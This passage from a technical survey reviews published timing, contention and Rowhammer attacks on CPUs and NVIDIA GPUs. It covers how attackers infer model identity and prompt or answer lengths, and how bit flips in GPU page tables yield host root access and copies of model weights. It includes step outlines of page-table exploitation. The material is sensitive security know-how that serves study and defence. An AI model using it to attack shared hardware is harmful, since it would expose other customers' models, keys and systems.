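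The difference between zeros and other values is large enough to measure only when AMX has been in a low-power state. Keeping AMX out of that state therefore also stops this attack, but raises power use by 2.59 to 12.33 per cent. Lenovo's 2024 firmware does not stop the attack.

### Why GPUs are different

Every speculative attack described above runs on a CPU. No well-known published attack appears to use speculative execution to extract data from a discrete GPU or another separate AI accelerator. This is weak evidence of safety, because researchers have studied CPUs for much longer and GPU manufacturers reveal little about how their chips work inside.

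A better reason to expect fewer such flaws is that GPUs have less need to predict. A CPU core works on one or two streams of instructions and has little else to do while it waits for memory, so running ahead on a prediction saves a lot of time. A GPU keeps many groups of threads ready at once. When one group waits for data, the chip switches to another and loses almost no time. Designers can therefore leave out most of the machinery for prediction and use the space for arithmetic. Spectre depends on instructions that run after a wrong prediction and are then cancelled, so it cannot work without wrong predictions.

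The argument covers only speculation. GPUs also save power, and Kalyanapu and colleagues expect that GPU matrix units could leak through their wake-up times, as AMX does. They tested only AMX, and their follow-up article lists other accelerators built into processor cores as an open question.

The GPU's driver runs in the host's kernel, on a processor that executes instructions speculatively. It accepts commands and sizes from programs that the operator may not trust. An attack that reads kernel memory, as Branch Privilege Injection did, can also read the driver's data there.

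## Experiments on shared accelerators: timing and contention

GPUs have little use for speculative execution, but programs that share a cache, link or processor still slow each other down. An attacker can run a harmless-looking program and time its operations to learn when and how heavily someone else is using the hardware.

These attacks produce a trace, a long series of delays that rise and fall with the victim's activity. They never read the victim's memory, so the attacker has to work out what caused the pattern. Usually the attacker runs known models on similar hardware beforehand, records their traces, and trains a classifier to recognise them.

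### From counters to timing

Early attacks relied on performance counters, which GPU manufacturers provide so that developers can measure how much work and memory traffic their programs generate. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, describes how Naghibijouybari and colleagues used them to spy on other programs on the same GPU, learning which website a browser was drawing and how many neurons a small neural network had. NVIDIA then restricted the counters to privileged users.

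Wei and colleagues got around that restriction in 2020 with LeakyDNN. They rented a virtual machine and installed an older GPU driver that still allowed access to the counters. By reading the counters while the GPU switched between their program and a victim's, they inferred details of three neural networks in training, including layer dimensions.

In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), Dutta and colleagues used a program running on one GPU to attack the second-level cache of another. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues point out that this works only if the attacker can access memory on the victim's GPU. Such access is plausible on a research group's shared machine, but much less so between cloud customers.

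### Links between GPUs

An attacker can also monitor the links between GPUs. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) presented early results from what it called the first timing attack on these links. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) developed the idea further with a program that repeatedly sends a fixed amount of data over NVLink. If a transfer takes longer than usual, somebody else is using the same link.

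Inside one virtual machine, the researchers identified which of 18 scientific and deep-learning applications was running, with an F1 score of up to 97.78 per cent. An F1 score combines how often the attacker's identifications are right with the share of true cases the attacker finds.

They also found a leak between virtual machines on Google's cloud. Each machine had its own GPUs, but physical links still connected the GPUs of different machines. The attacker could not send data over those links and so could not use timing, but one group of NVLink counters records all the traffic on a link, including other customers'. The attacker again installed an older driver to read these counters, and could identify which 3D character a victim was rendering, with an F1 score above 88 per cent.

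This is a serious failure of isolation, though the experiment between virtual machines did not involve a neural network. Zhang and colleagues also tested old hardware, the P100 and V100 GPUs, which use the first two generations of NVLink. They left the switches that connect GPUs in later servers for future work.

### Taking turns on one GPU

With time-slicing, programs don't run at the same moment, so there is little contention to measure. Kim and colleagues used the length of the victim's turns instead.

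NVIDIA doesn't fully document how long a turn can last. The researchers ran an empty loop beside another program and gradually lengthened it. Loops of up to about 2 milliseconds took no longer than when they ran alone. At 2.1 milliseconds the measured time jumped, because the GPU had interrupted the loop to give the other program a turn. Three NVIDIA cards from different generations all had this limit.

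The attacker therefore runs a loop slightly longer than one turn. Suppose the loop takes 2.5 milliseconds alone and 3.2 milliseconds when the victim is also running. About 0.2 milliseconds of the difference is overhead, so the victim's turn lasted about 0.5 milliseconds. A program's turn ends early if it runs out of work, so the length of each turn depends on what the program is doing. The attacker repeats the measurement thousands of times to get a trace of the victim's work.

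The loop uses almost no memory or cache, so detectors that look for unusual cache activity are unlikely to flag it. The attack doesn't work between two ordinary GPU programs under MPS, because they don't take turns.

### Memory barriers across MIG partitions

Gu and colleagues confirmed on an H100, a data-centre GPU, that a program in one MIG instance cannot push another instance's data out of the second-level cache, so Prime+Probe fails. But they found another way instances affect each other.

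A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a program finish its earlier reads and writes before starting later ones. It should affect only the program that issues it, but on the H100, barriers seem to trigger work in every instance's part of the cache. For a simple test program, NVIDIA's measuring tool counted fewer than 1,000 barrier requests while the other instance was idle and about 194,000 while a program in that instance issued barriers continuously.

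AI software rarely uses these barriers directly, but launching a GPU program on the H100 appears to issue them automatically. Language models launch a GPU program for each matrix multiplication or similar step. GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, made about 19,000 launches in one test run.

An attacker in another instance can detect the launches by timing many reads at once. Ordinary reads gave unsteady results, so the researchers also tried a special kind of read that apparently follows stricter ordering rules. These reads slowed by only about 0.7 per cent on average, but consistently enough for the researchers to clearly separate active periods from idle ones.

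They got the same results on the newer H200. On the older A100 and A30, barriers also crossed between instances, but the attack on language models failed because launching a program didn't issue any barriers. In this respect, NVIDIA's newer partitioning leaks more than the older version.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two more leaks between MIG instances on the GH200, a module that combines a host processor and a GPU. The hardware counts how often the GPU accesses each region of host memory. After 256 accesses, the default threshold, the driver moves the accessed page into GPU memory, where access is faster. All instances share one pool of counters, and about 360 to 380 pages exhaust it. A busy victim can therefore displace the attacker's counters, and the attacker notices that a page has not moved when it should have. The second leak occurs because the instances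 also share a driver, so the attacker's pages move more slowly while the driver is handling the victim's requests.

NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection. The leak is coarse in the sense that the attacker can't read text, but it still reveals which model is running and roughly how long a prompt is.

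### Separate GPUs, shared host memory

A customer who rents a whole GPU avoids time-slicing and MIG, but the GPU still shares host memory with the others in the server. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) exploited this sharing to build a side channel that needs neither NVLink nor performance counters.

The attacker's GPU repeatedly reads the attacker's own data in host memory while the victim's GPU writes to host memory. The IOMMU translates the address of each page the victim's GPU uses and keeps recent translations in a small cache. If the victim's GPU uses too many pages for that cache, the IOMMU must fetch translations from host memory. These fetches compete with the attacker's reads at the memory controller, the circuit that handles access to the memory.

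Several tests support this explanation. With the victim transferring 4 gigabytes per second, the attacker's reads took 80 nanoseconds longer when the victim spread its writes over many pages than when it reused a few. Switching off the IOMMU removed the delay and switching it back on restored it, though the researchers caution that this may also change other parts of the transfer. On a server with two processors, a victim using the same memory controller added 336 nanoseconds to reads that otherwise took 845, while a victim on the other controller added 0.3. Switching off the IOMMU would be a bad remedy because the server would lose the protection it provides.

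### Identifying the model

The most common result is identifying which model is running. Gu and colleagues tested 20 language models on the partitioned H100. They recorded 300 three-second traces per model, with varying prompts, and their classifier reached an average F1 score of 94.28 per cent.

The time-slice attack did about as well on 20 image-recognition models during training, with an average score of 94.40 per cent on three consumer cards. It needed only one pass through 4,000 training images. The score fell slightly, to 94.00 per cent, when the victim trained on images the attacker had not used to prepare the classifier. On the GH200, Nazaraliyev and colleagues also distinguished language models with accuracy of around 90 per cent or more.

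Random guessing among 20 models would be right 5 per cent of the time, so these are strong results. But this kind of classifier can only output models on its list. An attacker normally can't record examples of a company's private model to add to that list, so the classifier will at best match it to a similar model.

In *TEXAS*, a master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan, Motta measured contention in the GPU units that read image textures and in a path for copying data into fast local memory. Motta's classifier sorted 30 workloads into five categories, such as language-type models and image generators, with F1 scores above 0.90. Scores for identifying individual models ranged from 0.63 to 0.96 and were lowest for models of similar structure.

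A model's name is often public, but Gu and colleagues argue that it can still be sensitive when a service chooses between models according to the user's question, because an attacker who learns the name can infer something about the question. Knowing the name also helps an attacker exploit that model's known weaknesses.

### Recovering the layer structure

An attacker who identifies a public model can look up its layers. Working out the structure of an unknown model is much harder, and there is less evidence that it can be done. LeakyDNN recovered parts of the structure of three fairly simple networks. Motta tried to estimate the number of certain layers in image-recognition models from the traces.

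The time-slice traces contain information about a model's structure. VGG-13, an image-recognition model, has two more layers than VGG-11, and its repeating pattern is visibly longer. Kim and colleagues used such differences to choose between known models but did not reconstruct new ones. None of these experiments recovered the complete structure of an unknown large language model.

### Inferring lengths and refusals

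A language model first processes the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, about three-quarters of an English word on average. These two stages launch GPU programs at different rates, so an attacker can tell them apart and time each one.

Gu and colleagues used the barrier channel on GPT-Neo to determine the exact number of tokens in answers of 30 to 100 tokens, with 97.4 per cent accuracy. They could also estimate prompt length, but this was very difficult for some models, such as Llama-3.2 1B, because the first stage is too short. On the GH200, estimates of the length of the text a model had processed were off by an average of 4.6 tokens.

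The lengths of a prompt and its answer reveal little about their wording, but they can indicate the task. For example, a long prompt followed by a short answer suggests summarization.

Song and colleagues estimated the length of answers through host memory. Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, their estimates had a rank correlation of up to 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 means that all the answers are in the right order. But the researchers had set the answer lengths themselves, and the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model decided when to stop. The attack also has to find the beginning and end of each answer in the trace, which worked in only six of nine test runs on the larger models. For sorting answers into short, medium and long, the attack was no better on most models than a crude measure of how busy the victim was.

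An attacker can use the same measurements to detect that a model refused a request, if its refusals are shorter than its normal answers. On a small Qwen2.5 model, the researchers recognised refusals with a balanced accuracy of 95.5 per cent (the average of the accuracies for refusals and for answers). On the 14-billion-parameter version, two of three runs gave 65 and 82 per cent, and the third failed. The method was unreliable on Llama-3.1 8B and failed completely on Mistral-7B, which mostly answered the prohibited requests at full length. When the method works, the attacker learns that another customer made a request the model refused, which is more sensitive information than the length of a response.

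The attack requires a victim that writes to host memory steadily, for example because the model is too large for the GPU and part of it stays in host memory. Song and colleagues also tried to attack vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, while it moved KV caches to host memory, but found no leak in four configurations, including one with 48 simultaneous requests. These transfers come in short bursts, and the channel seems to need average traffic of at least about 2 gigabytes per second.

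### Why the weights don't leak this way

None of these attacks recovered a model's weights. The delays depend mostly on how much data a program moves and how long it runs, and both are nearly the same for two models with the same structure and different weights. An attacker sharing the GPU would therefore see little difference between them.

A covert channel could carry weights, but only if the attacker already has a program inside the victim's environment that can read them. Even then it would be slow. At the measured transmission rates, ignoring the extra time needed to correct errors, sending a 32-byte key and the 140 gigabytes of a model with 70 billion weights would take roughly this long:

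| Channel | Rate in bits per second | 32-byte key | 140 gigabytes of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink contention | 70,590 | 4 milliseconds | 6 months |
| Page counters on the GH200 | 8,500 | 0.03 seconds | 4 years |
| Memory barriers between MIG instances | 1,570 | 0.16 seconds | 23 years |
| Host memory | 20 | 13 seconds | 1,800 years |

All four channels are fast enough to transmit keys. A covert channel is useful to an attacker who has planted a program in a system with no network access, because the program can pass a key to a neighbour without opening a network connection.

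### Preparation, noise and placement

Most of these attacks require preparation on hardware that matches the target. Kim and colleagues adjusted their loop for each card and recorded 100 training passes of every candidate model. Motta had to retrain the classifier with data from the target device. Gu and colleagues trained and tested on the same H100 system. For host memory, Song and colleagues calibrated their estimates on one run of the victim's model and then applied them to a fresh run. An attacker can rent the same type of GPU and download public models, so preparation costs money but is rarely an obstacle. A bigger problem is that the provider's driver, settings or mix of customers may differ from those in the attacker's recordings.

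Other programs running on the same GPU can reduce the attack's accuracy. In the time-slice study, the average F1 score on an RTX 4090 fell to 85.87 per cent when the same number of background programs ran during preparation and attack. When the number differed between the two stages, the score fell to 67.67 per cent on average and 50.16 per cent in the worst case. Kim and colleagues suggest that the attacker could check how busy the GPU is and choose a suitable classifier. This seems reasonable, although a cloud's workload may change faster than the attacker can adapt.

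Gu and colleagues measured the effect of noise only on their covert channel. Its capacity fell from 1.57 to 0.77 kilobits per second when two other programs were each launching 3,000 GPU programs per second. They tested language model identification on a GPU with no other workloads.

Real services also process several users' prompts together in a batch to keep the GPU busy, whereas Gu and colleagues assumed one prompt at a time. With larger batches, an attacker may see that some answers finished earlier than others but can't reliably match each length to its prompt. Similarly, the host-memory attack can't separate requests that come within about a second of each other. The researchers argue that MIG customers often run small models for personal use, with one prompt at a time, and this is probably true of some. But the published attacks on prompts and answers work worst against large services,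 which are the most attractive targets.

The attacker's program must also run on the same GPU or server as the victim's, and the cloud provider normally decides where customers' programs run. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite earlier research that achieved this shared placement in commercial clouds. Their own experiments and some of the others used rented machines, so the leaks are not limited to one laboratory's hardware. In all of these experiments, however, the researchers ran both programs themselves. The experiments show what an attacker can learn when sharing hardware with a victim, but not how often an attacker could get onto the same hardware as a chosen victim.

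### Accelerators from other manufacturers

All the experiments above used NVIDIA GPUs. Gu and colleagues had no access to AMD's MI300X, which has a partitioning feature similar to MIG, but they informed AMD of their findings. Kim and colleagues didn't test the time-slice attack on AMD or Intel GPUs, but they expect it to work because both use similar time-slicing and provide the necessary timing functions.

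No well-known published attack seems to use timing to let one customer spy on another through a TPU (Google's AI accelerator) or an NPU (the kind of AI accelerator built into phones and laptops). For TPUs and other custom chips, Mohammadi and colleagues mainly describe leaks through power use and radio emission. The lack of published attacks is poor evidence that the chips are safe from timing attacks. Outside researchers can buy an NVIDIA card and study it for months, but TPUs are mostly available only through Google's cloud. NPUs usually serve a single owner, so attacks between customers matter less there.

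### Defences and their costs

The surest defence is to give each customer a whole GPU, which protects them from the time-slice attack and from leaks between MIG instances. But this wastes money if the customer's model would fit into one of seven instances, because most of the GPU sits idle.

A dedicated GPU doesn't stop attacks through NVLink or host memory. To counter NVLink attacks, a provider can assign all linked GPUs to the same customer. To counter the host-memory attack, it can place customers on different memory controllers, which almost eliminated the signal in Song and colleagues' tests. Only two customers could then probably share a server with eight GPUs and two processors. The researchers didn't measure the cost.

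MIG is a cheaper compromise, and Kim and colleagues recommend it as a defence against their own attack because programs in different instances don't take turns running. It is less flexible, since an instance can't use computing units that another leaves idle. All instances still share the PCIe connection to the host, and earlier studies used contention there to spy on models in training and on models too large for GPU memory.

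On A100-generation GPUs, instances also shared a cache of address translations, which let attackers identify image-recognition models as they loaded. NVIDIA says the Hopper generation fixed that leak, but Hopper GPUs then turned out to leak through barriers at every program launch. Gu and colleagues tested drivers released between August 2024 and July 2025 and saw no difference in this leak.

Providers that keep time-slicing could give every program turns of equal length, so that the length reveals nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest doing this through NVIDIA's software for Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across servers. For this to work, the GPU would have to stay idle for the rest of a turn when a program finishes early. A program with half a millisecond of work would then waste three-quarters of a two-millisecond turn.

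Coarser timers are easier to introduce. Kim and colleagues used timing functions with a resolution of half a microsecond to distinguish turns that differed by hundreds of microseconds, so a timer would have to be about a thousand times coarser to hide the difference in a single measurement. That would frustrate developers who use the same timers to find slow parts of their programs, and the researchers warn that attackers may find other ways to measure time.

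Zhang and colleagues recommend restricting the NVLink counters as well. NVIDIA's driver already offers this option, but it doesn't help if customers can install an older driver. The provider would have to enforce the restriction outside the customer's virtual machine.

The victim can also hide its activity by padding it with extra work. To counter the host-memory attack, Song and colleagues made the victim use the same amount of host memory whatever it was doing, then let the attacker retrain. The attacker's accuracy in telling a large transfer from a small one fell from 96 per cent to 70 per cent with 64 mebibytes of padding, and to chance with 256 mebibytes. The victim has to keep writing to the extra memory, and the researchers don't claim the overhead is low.

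A customer could defend against the barrier attack by renting a second MIG instance and issuing random barriers from it. Issuing them from the model's own program would avoid the extra rent but slow that program's memory accesses considerably. Developers could also combine many short GPU programs into a few long ones, leaving fewer launches to detect. This can make a model faster, but it takes a lot of engineering work and is difficult when the model depends on NVIDIA's closed-source libraries.

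Constant-time execution, in which every request takes equally long, would completely hide the length of answers. It is inefficient for language models because their answers vary so much in length. If a service made every answer take as long as one of 100 tokens, a 30-token answer would occupy the model for more than three times as long as necessary. Batching prompts is usually a better choice. It hides less, but it uses the GPU more efficiently, and large services already do it.

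## Experiments with induced memory errors: Rowhammer on GPUs

The strongest Rowhammer attacks can read a victim's memory, which the timing attacks on shared GPUs can't do. Rowhammer changes bits that the attacker has no permission to write, and a single changed bit in a page table can let the attacker's program read everything on the GPU, including model weights, prompts and keys.

Researchers had used Rowhammer against CPU memory for about a decade before anyone demonstrated it on a separate graphics card. Between July 2025 and August 2026, three research groups published five attacks on NVIDIA cards with GDDR6 memory. The first attack damaged models but revealed nothing about them. The latest gave an ordinary program full control of the host even with ECC switched on, though only on one tested card.

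### How repeated access flips a bit

A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the hardware regularly refreshes every row of cells, once every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6. To read from a row, the chip must first activate the whole row, and each activation makes the neighbouring rows leak a little faster. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell next to it can lose so much charge that its bit reads as the opposite value.

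The attacker accesses only rows that it owns. Permission checks don't help, because the attacker's program never asks to write to the neighbouring row.

Newer memory tends to need fewer activations to flip a bit. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues cite minimum counts of about 139,000 for DDR3 (an older type of computer memory), 10,000 for its successor DDR4, and 4,800 for LPDDR4 (used in phones). On four GDDR6 cards, the weakest cells flipped after 12,300 to 15,800 activations.

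Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, a circuit in the memory chip designed to detect heavily used rows and give their neighbours an extra refresh. The circuit can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers also access many decoy rows, and it often misses the row whose neighbours they want to corrupt.

Rowhammer is harder on GPUs because NVIDIA doesn't publish which address belongs to which row, and because GPU memory responds more slowly than CPU memory and refreshes more often, which leaves time for fewer activations in between. Researchers worked out the layout by timing memory reads. Rows are grouped into banks, and each bank can hold only one open row at a time, so reading two rows in the same bank takes longer than reading two rows in different banks.

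### GPUHammer: damaged models

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) overcame these difficulties on an RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. According to Hu and colleagues, the GPUHammer team found eight bit flips in four banks after roughly 30 hours, or about 16 flips per gigabyte.

The Toronto researchers used these flips to corrupt the weights of neural networks in the same GPU's memory, which greatly reduced the networks' accuracy. One flip can do a lot of damage if it hits a weight's exponent, the bits that set the number's scale. A common 16-bit format has a five-bit exponent, and changing its top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 65,536. A weight of 0.02 then becomes about 1,311 and can overwhelm the other weights in the calculation.

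However, damaging a model doesn't reveal its weights. GPUHammer also gave the attacker little choice about which bits to change, because only certain weak cells flip. In 2026, the same laboratory and two other groups independently found a much more useful target for these few flips.

### From one flipped bit to all of the GPU's memory

GPU page tables are stored in the same memory as customers' data, so hammering can flip bits in them too. Suppose an entry in the attacker's table contains page number 5, which is 0101 in binary. If the first bit flips, the entry contains 1101, or 13, and the attacker's program reaches page 13 instead.

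If page 13 contains somebody else's data, the attacker can read or change that one page. If it contains another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker's program can write any page number into that table and so reach any page on the GPU without flipping another bit.

A random flip is unlikely to have this effect, so the attacker has to arrange the memory in advance. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues did this in four steps:

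1. The attacker's program searches its own memory for cells that flip and remembers where they are.
2. It releases a page that contains a weak cell just when the driver needs space for a new page table, so the driver puts the table there.
3. It hammers the neighbouring rows until an entry in the table changes. The program has labelled all its own pages, so it can tell whether the changed entry now leads to one of them.
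4. If so, it releases that page and gets the driver to put a second page table there. The program can then edit the second table through the changed entry.

The second step requires precise timing, and the driver doesn't notify programs when it creates a page table. The researchers filled the GPU's memory so that any new page table forced the driver to move other data to the host, which caused a measurable delay. They used this timing side channel to determine when to release the page.

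The experiment produced 34 bit flips in six memory banks, nine of them in useful positions. Finding each usable flip took about three hours, and the rest of the attack took 17 seconds on average. The third step succeeded in 22 of 50 attempts, and the program repeated it after each failure.

### GDDRHammer and GeForge

Hu and colleagues increased the number of flips by hammering the rows on both sides of the victim's row. Rows with consecutive numbers are not always next to each other on the chip, so the team first had to work out their physical order. They also hammered several banks at once. They report an average of 129 flips per bank, 64 times as many as with GPUHammer.

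Tests of 25 cards from NVIDIA's Ampere and newer Ada generations produced bit flips on nearly all the RTX A6000s. This makes it less likely that the single card tested in GPUHammer was unusually weak.

In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues found more than 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card. They also attacked a different part of the GPU's page tables, the upper levels, whose entries contain the locations of lower-level tables. They changed one of these entries so that the GPU used a fake page table they had written in memory they controlled.

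Both groups then extended their attacks from the GPU to the host. An attacker who controls a GPU page table can point its entries at host memory, and if the IOMMU is off, the GPU can read or write any part of that memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the IOMMU is off in default BIOS settings.

The GDDRHammer abstract claims read and write access to all of the host's memory. The later GPUThor paper says GDDRHammer also gained root, the account with full control of a Linux system. The difference matters little in practice, because a program that can write anywhere in the kernel's memory can change the record of its own privileges and become root. Wan and colleagues list root access among their results.

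### Stealing keys from GPU memory

GPUBreach went further than the other two in showing what an attacker could steal. Lin and colleagues first tried to steal secret keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's encryption library. The victim's program repeatedly ran a key exchange, in which two computers agree on a secret key.

Each key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, and copying the whole memory took more than 10 seconds, so the attacker had to know in advance where to look. NVIDIA's software usually puts a program's data in the same places each time the program runs. To prevent leaks of leftover data, it also overwrites memory with zeros when the program releases it. The researchers filled the free memory with a known pattern, let the victim program run once, and looked for pages that now contained zeros, since these were pages the victim had used and released. That left about 100 candidates.

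The attacker's program then watched the amount of free memory to see when the victim started another key exchange, and copied the candidate pages. Copying 2 megabytes took 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds, fast enough to catch some of the keys. The program recovered the complete private key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges.

The success rate is 4.4 per cent, which is low for an attack the paper calls reliable. If a service used a new key for every connection, an attacker who also recorded the traffic could decrypt about one connection in 23. A key that stayed in GPU memory for minutes would be much easier to steal.

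### Copying a language model's weights

Weights are an easier target because they stay in GPU memory while the model is running. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues describe an attacker who shares a GPU with a long-running program that serves a language model. They tested models from four families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma), each with 7 or 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes.

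A complete copy took about a minute and a half. At that speed, copying a 140-gigabyte model with 70 billion weights would take about 13 minutes, compared with more than three days at Meltdown's best rate. But a model of that size wouldn't fit on one A6000, and the attacker would still have to send the copy out of the data centre.

The researchers used the copied weights only to identify the model's family. For each layer, they calculated the weights' average, spread and share of zeros, then compared these with the values for known models. This took about 15 minutes. The method matched all seven fine-tuned or republished versions to the right family, with similarity scores of at least 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The margin was sometimes small, since Mistral models also scored 0.94 against Llama 2.

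The researchers left turning the copy into a working model to future research. For a model with a known structure, this probably only requires finding where each layer starts and putting the pieces in order, because the attacker already has the actual weights. A private model with an unknown structure would take more work.

The same access lets an attacker change the software that runs a model. The researchers altered one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, and the accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from 57–80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Checking the weights would not reveal this attack, because it leaves them unchanged.

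### Root on the host with the IOMMU on

Even with the IOMMU on, the GPU can write to memory that the driver shares with it. This memory includes a queue through which the GPU's management processor sends messages to the driver. The driver treats every message in the queue as coming from this trusted processor, but an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can write to the queue too.

Each message includes its own length. The driver copied messages into a space of fixed size without checking that they would fit. Lin and colleagues forged a message with an excessive length, so the driver copied past the end of the space and overwrote some of its own records, including an address to which it would later write. By changing that address, the researchers could write four bytes anywhere in the kernel's memory, which was enough to give their own program root privileges.

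The Hacker News (2026) quotes Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, as attributing the last step of the attack to "memory-safety bugs in the NVIDIA driver".

The team found dozens of places where the driver used data from the GPU without checking it. The root attack worked with a wide range of driver versions. It also worked on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card with simulated bit flips, because the researchers couldn't produce real ones on those cards. The conference's reviewers noted that the team had shown actual flips and a complete attack on only one GPU.

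The attacker must also learn certain kernel addresses through a separate side channel, and the GPU needs a reset afterwards, which an operator might notice. Root access matters more on a shared workstation, or where customers' containers share one kernel, because it gives the attacker control over everyone else's programs. It matters less when a customer rents a virtual machine with its own GPU, because that customer usually runs the driver inside the machine and is already root there.

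### GPUThor: thousands of times more flips

All four attacks produced far fewer flips than the best attacks on CPU memory, which have reached 550,000 flips per gigabyte on DDR4. This was partly because they spent most of their time on decoy rows, accessing each about as often as the row next to the victim.

Attackers on CPUs already accessed the important row more often than the decoys. This worked poorly on GPUs because the hardware combines repeated requests for the same row to save time, so several requests may cause only one activation. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) arranged the requests so that the GPU didn't combine them. They also found that target row refresh acts much less often than earlier researchers had assumed, which leaves more time to hammer without interference. Together, these findings let them activate the important row 6.6 times as often as in GPUHammer.

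They tested four Ampere cards with ECC off. On each card they hammered four banks for 24 hours apiece, using both GPUHammer's method and their own:

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer's method | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor's flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,000 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,000 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,000 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,000 |

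The paper's headline claim of up to 23,500 times more flips compares GPUThor on an A5000 with the 16 flips per gigabyte that GPUHammer originally produced on an A6000. On the same card, the increase is 143 to 2,602 times. The extra flips make the attack on page tables faster. With GPUHammer's method, the attack took almost 22 hours on the A6000, most of it spent finding a usable flip. With GPUThor, it took about a minute on all four cards.

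### Why error correction fails at three flips

The earlier attacks worked only with error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. The ECC on NVIDIA's cards can correct one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. Three flips defeat it, and a simpler code with the same abilities shows why.

Suppose the memory stores every bit as four copies, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. The hardware corrects an error by choosing whichever of these is closer to what it reads. Starting from 0000:

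- After one flip, it reads 0001. This is closer to 0000, so the hardware restores the right value.
- After two flips, it reads 0011. This is equally far from both, so the hardware knows there is an error but can't correct it.
- After three flips, it reads 0111. This is closer to 1111, so the hardware changes the last correct bit and reports that it has repaired a single error.

The error-correcting code on the A6000 behaved the same way. When three bits flipped in one block, the GPU changed a fourth bit, reported a corrected error and let the program continue with the wrong data.

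NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code. Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they saw that each 16-byte block has one extra byte for error correction. A textbook code that corrects any single-bit flip and detects any double-bit flip in 16 bytes needs nine extra bits, not eight, so the real design probably differs in some detail.

GPUHammer's 16 flips per gigabyte were too sparse for two to be likely to fall in the same block. If flips are scattered at random, ten times as many flips produce about a hundred times as many double flips and a thousand times as many triple flips. By this rule, the tested part of the A5000 should have had about 265 double flips and less than one triple flip. The researchers found 306 double flips and two triple flips. The four cards together had 387 double flips, but only the A5000 had triple flips while ECC was off.

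### Errors that the GPU handles too late

The researchers could test with ECC enabled only on the A6000, which was in their own laboratory. The other three cards were in a cloud whose provider didn't let customers enable ECC. In four banks of the A6000, they observed 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't correct, and one triple bit flip that it misclassified as a correctable error.

A memory error can do harm even after the GPU detects it. The GPU responds by stopping every running program and then needs a reset, but Lin and colleagues found that stopping the programs takes about 10 milliseconds. During that time, programs can still use the damaged data, and the GPU still follows damaged page-table entries.

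Ten milliseconds was enough time for the attack because the researchers had prepared it in advance. They predicted where the damaged page table entry would lead and put a second page table there. Once the entry changed, their program used it to reach the host's memory and gain root privileges in less than one millisecond. The program kept those privileges after the GPU stopped. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in a suitable position for this attack.

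The double-flip route to root works only with the IOMMU off, because GPUBreach's attack on the driver takes longer than the 10 milliseconds available. The triple-flip route doesn't have this time limit, so the researchers could use that attack to become root with both ECC and the IOMMU on, though this result depends on one triple flip on one card.

Preparation was also much slower than with ECC off. The GPU normally replaces a row after a detected error, which would remove the weak cells the attacker needs. To avoid this, the researchers searched for the two or three weak bits in a block one at a time, without flipping them together, which took about four days. They also assumed the attacker was the only user of the GPU, because other programs would make it harder to predict where the driver puts page tables. They did not show that one customer can read another's weights or keys on a card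 with ECC on.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service needs much less preparation. GPUThor caused about one detected error per hour on the A6000, and each one stopped every program on the card. If recovery takes about 20 minutes, as it can in a cloud, the GPU would be unavailable for almost a quarter of the day.

### Which cards and settings are at risk

The results for all five attacks, using the flip rates on an RTX A6000 that the GPUThor paper lists, are:

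| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Furthest result | ECC | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damaged model accuracy | Off | Not relevant |
| GeForge | 18 | Root on the host | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Root on the host | Off | On |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Read and write access to all host memory | Off | Off |
| GPUThor, double flip | 114,488 | Root on the host | On | Off |
| GPUThor, triple flip | 114,488 | Root on the host | On | On |

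The figure for GDDRHammer is uncertain, as Hu and colleagues themselves report around 2,000 flips per gigabyte of hammered memory.

GPUThor produced no flips on several other cards, including the A30, which uses an older generation of HBM; the RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X, a faster type of GDDR6; and Ada cards with ordinary GDDR6, such as the L4 and L40. The paper's main text says the attack worked on every Ampere card with GDDR6 that the team tested, but its appendix lists two with no flips, the A10 and the laptop RTX 3080.

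The HBM result is the most important for large AI services, because most data-centre accelerators use HBM. None of the five attacks has produced a flip on such a card, so no one has shown that Rowhammer can steal weights from the GPUs that run the largest models. But this is limited evidence that HBM is safe, because Lin and colleagues searched only one gigabyte on each of these additional cards, used patterns designed for GDDR6, and tested no GPU with the newer HBM3 or HBM3e. They suggest that the cards without flips may have different versions of target row refresh, which a more sophisticated pattern might defeat. NVIDIA's July 2025 notice lists the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations as possibly affected.

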